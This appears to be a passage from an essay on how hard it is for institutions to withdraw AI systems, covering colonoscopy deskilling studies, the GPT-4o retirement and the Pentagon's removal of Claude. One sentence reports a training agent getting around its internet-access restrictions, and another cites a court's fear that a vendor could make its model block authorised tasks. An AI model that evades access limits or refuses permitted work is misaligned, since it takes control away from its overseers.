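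Suppose a neighbouring town opens a new office that can choose either the safeguard or the same system, already set up to give a benefit of 10 a year. Over five years the system is worth 50 and the safeguard 60, so the new office chooses the safeguard. The older office values both the same way, but it keeps the system only because leaving would cost another 26. After four adjustments the system would be worth 70 over five years, and even the new office would prefer it. The older office's exit cost would then be 42, but the office would keep the system even without that cost.

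The safeguard's failure depends on the office always looking five years ahead. Suppose instead that the vendor will retire the system five years after the first review, so the office has one year less of benefit to lose each year. The total cost of dropping the system would then be 40, 50, 56, 58 and 56 at successive reviews, and the safeguard would pass every time. These totals are if anything too high, since the office will eventually have to pay for leaving whatever it decides now.

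The manager also has to estimate the exit cost, usually without having tried to leave. If she estimates it at 26 after two adjustments when it is really 8, the true total is 58 and she has given up the safeguard by mistake. This is close to a misanticipated reaction, except that she has misjudged her own office rather than another person.

### Skills that fade

Withdrawing a system is hard partly because people may no longer be good at the work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting growths. The clinics used the software only on some days, so the same doctors still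 did part of their work without it.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

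Other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The patients differed too, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

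The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). So the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most important growths, though these were too rare to compare precisely.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, offer another interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as examining the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

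A Norwegian trial tested withdrawal more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

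| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed reliably from its rate at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

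The trial can't exclude a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the system was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14), and about 17 months of extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

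An institution that withdraws an AI system has to get through a period of worse work, which is a real but limited burden if the effect is temporary. If the loss lasts, the institution bears it every year.

Loss of skill also makes it harder to tell a system's benefit from the harm that withdrawing it would do. Budzyń and his co-authors note in their reply that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it makes the doctors in the comparison group worse at working without it. The benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose a caseworker sorts 90 claims in 100 correctly by hand and the software sorts 94, a benefit of 4 claims. After a year without practice, the caseworker sorts only 86 correctly, so the benefit appears to be 8 although the software is no better. Some of the 10 points that critics treat as real benefit could come from lost skill, in which case leverage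 is greater than 8.

### Bans and outages

A sudden interruption shows what people do before they have time to prepare. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the GitHub output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

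The recovery doesn't show that programmers could manage without ChatGPT. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so some programmers had probably regained access to it.

Outages last only hours, so they are an even weaker test of what would happen if the system were withdrawn. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in shares fell while ChatGPT was down, evidently because some investors relied on it for that day's decisions. But an investor who expects the service back by the evening can wait, which doesn't show what she would do if it never returned. Similarly, a benefits office that stops work during a two-hour outage hasn't tested its fallback.

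### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported at the time that the older models disappeared from a consumer's account as soon as that account received GPT-5.

Users protested within hours, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers. He later promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

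This is the kind of reversal Friedrich's test requires, and an observer can trace it to users. OpenAI hadn't foreseen their reaction. Altman admitted the company had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the campaign. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent described feeling attached to it. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around its output, and one creative professional called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the most visible protesters were a small and probably unusual group.

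OpenAI tried again six months later. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it didn't reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) explained that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The preparation fits Friedrich's rule, but this is OpenAI's own account of its motives, and it may have wanted friendlier models anyway.

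The 0.1 per cent figure may also understate demand for GPT-4o, which had returned only for paying users. If the percentage includes free users, most of the people counted could not choose the model. If 5 per cent of users paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. The company had also reduced GPT-4o's role before retiring it. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

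*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argued that users' attachment to a model makes it harder to discontinue, and that providers may keep old models longer than is technically sensible to avoid a backlash. OpenAI did keep GPT-4o for another six months, but then withdrew it. Users had enough influence to delay the withdrawal, and perhaps to change the replacement, but not enough to keep the model.

Under Dowding's response test, this influence belonged to the users, who could complain publicly and cancel subscriptions when OpenAI threatened something they valued. GPT-4o wrote a eulogy for itself during the GPT-5 launch, but only because OpenAI asked for one. Crediting the model with a response would require chat logs in which it encouraged users to protest without being asked.

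Organisations had more ways to soften the change. Businesses that reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could still use a version of GPT-4o after February. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, and that the latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A company could therefore keep using a model called GPT-4o, but its prompts might no longer work as before. GPT-5.1, one of the two replacements that OpenAI said it had shaped with GPT-4o's users in mind, left ChatGPT soon afterwards, on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

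### Claude at the Pentagon

In the GPT-4o case a vendor withdrew a system from its customers, but in the US government's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a customer tried to withdraw from its vendor. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The company refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to "all lawful use", and negotiations failed.

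On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Defense Department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Two weeks later, Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) described a situation much like the benefits office's after several years of adjustments. Palantir's Maven, a platform for military intelligence and targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing some of that work by hand in Microsoft Excel.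 People who spoke to Reuters said the department kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after blacklisting it.

Some users delayed complying, and others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. They were adjusting in advance to a reversal that hadn't happened by early October. Most users complied, though, and one official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this". Officials could predict their superiors' actions much more easily than a replacement model's.

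Mint's *‘Extraordinary circumstances’* reports that a department memo of 6 March offered exemptions for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. The number of exemptions granted would be a good measure of leverage. The memo itself shows only that officials expected some units to have trouble giving up the system.

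The same memo told officials to remove Claude from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. If a system's importance were enough to protect its supplier, these should have been among the last systems to have Claude removed. The department evidently feared having the wrong supplier there more than the disruption of changing.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. The 180 days ran out around the start of September with the work unfinished. On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department was about to finish moving its classified work and had begun to deploy models tuned for military use. In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, published after a court ruling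 of 25 September, a spokesperson says the department has stopped using Anthropic's products.

If that statement is complete, the whole withdrawal took about seven months. The estimate of 12 to 18 months may have been too pessimistic, or it may have been right about particular systems, since a department can stop using a product before it has a certified replacement that works as well. Records of how long former Claude users took to do the same tasks in October would help determine which.

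The courts ruled differently on the department's two designations, which rested on different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside. The law behind it defined a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that that definition didn't cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that refers to "any person". The second ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

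Under Dowding's test, the influence in this episode clearly belonged to Anthropic and the users, and it wasn't enough to keep Claude in the department. Anthropic responded to the challenge by suing in two courts, with supporting submissions from Microsoft and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, and won one of the cases. Users responded by delaying. There is no sign that Claude resisted its removal.

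Friedrich's test provides less evidence of influence. The California ruling is a reversal, but it followed from the wording of a law rather than the department's need for Claude. The missed deadline is better evidence of reliance, although a delay of about a month is small for an institution whose staff considered Claude the best model available.

An anticipated reaction did influence the department, but it worked against the vendor. The appeals court said that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks it considered authorised. Officials foresaw what the company might do and found other suppliers instead of limiting their plans to suit it. Switching suppliers is one of Emerson's remedies for dependence, and this case is a serious counterexample to the idea that an institution will defer to a system because it needs it.

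Few institutions could do the same. The defence secretary could order a withdrawal and punish people who ignored him, and three large companies had models ready for testing. A benefits manager, for example, can't offer a rival vendor a $200 million contract. Because the department changed its model and its vendor at the same time, the case also can't show which of its earlier adjustments suited Claude and which suited Anthropic's terms.

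### Fable 5 and OpenAI's pause

The suspension of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, lasted about 18 days in 2026. A temporary suspension is a weaker test than the Pentagon's order, because customers who expect a model back can wait or use a substitute in the meantime without rebuilding anything. The model's return isn't evidence of customers' influence either, unless it can be traced to them. A model may also come back because engineers repaired a fault or an authority withdrew an objection.

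Billing records from before, during and after the 18 days could show how much customers relied on the model. Suppose 100 offices used it, and when it was withdrawn, 80 moved to another model within two days and 20 stopped the work. If 60 of the 80 never came back, switching was easy and the substitute was good enough. If nearly all of them returned as soon as they could, either the model was better or the substitute was awkward to use, and only the offices could say which. The 20 that stopped either had no usable fallback or had work that could wait.

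In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause is mainly a test of how far a developer relies on its own systems. It mainly affects OpenAI itself, by delaying research and products, and OpenAI was willing to stop despite relying on those models. This provides little evidence about whether a hospital or a benefits office could manage without a model that its staff use every day.

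### What lowers the cost of leaving

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that delegating work to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, who may still be able to replace the system and revise the arrangement. Keeping that ability costs money, but in the model of the benefits office, even a fairly expensive precaution can be worthwhile. Suppose that after two adjustments the office works without the software one day a month. This reduces the yearly benefit from 10 to 9 but keeps the exit cost at 12 instead of 26. Dropping the system would then cost 57 (45 in lost benefits plus the exit cost of 12), so the safeguard worth 60 would pass.

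The manager could also use a day without the software to learn how long the queue gets and which files nobody can open. Pentagon officials kept some work going with Excel, so even a crude fallback can be useful. They considered the change wasteful, though, and an office that had practised might have lost less time. Neither the Pentagon example nor the Italian ban lets us compare prepared users with unprepared ones, so the case for drills rests mostly on common sense.

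To maintain skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. They don't report a trial of this, and it may not work. Doctors at the Polish clinics already had days without AI, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Deliberate practice with feedback might do better than ordinary work on days when the software is off. The Norwegian results are more encouraging about recovery. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

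Interchangeable suppliers are the factor best supported by an actual withdrawal, in which the Pentagon replaced Claude with models that other companies already sold. They also make a large difference in the model. If a rival's system gives the same benefit and can produce written reasons, the office keeps its benefit when it switches, and its only loss is the exit cost. That cost is 26 after two adjustments, far below the safeguard's value of 60, and the safeguard keeps passing until the seventh adjustment. But switching won't get claimants their reasons if every product on the market returns only a category and a score.

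Switching suppliers is also harder than it looks when an institution's data and habits fit only one of them. Wu cites Engels, who argues that users who can't take their data with them can become locked in to a platform and lose bargaining power when its prices or services change. An office can reduce this risk by keeping its records in a format that other products can read, and by writing down why it made each adjustment. It also needs to know where the system is, because it can't plan to replace a component it doesn't know is there. Turner thought that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

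Notice from the vendor also helps. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users no transition period in August 2025 and reversed the withdrawal within about a day. In 2026 it gave users two weeks and did not reverse its decision. The comparison is suggestive, but by then OpenAI had also changed the newer models and many users had already moved. Wu reviews research on software interfaces that similarly recommends warning users and pointing them to an alternative before removing anything.

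OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited period in which organisations can keep using certain older models while they adapt their work. An office that carries on as before during that period will find it as hard to give up the old model on the last day as on the first.
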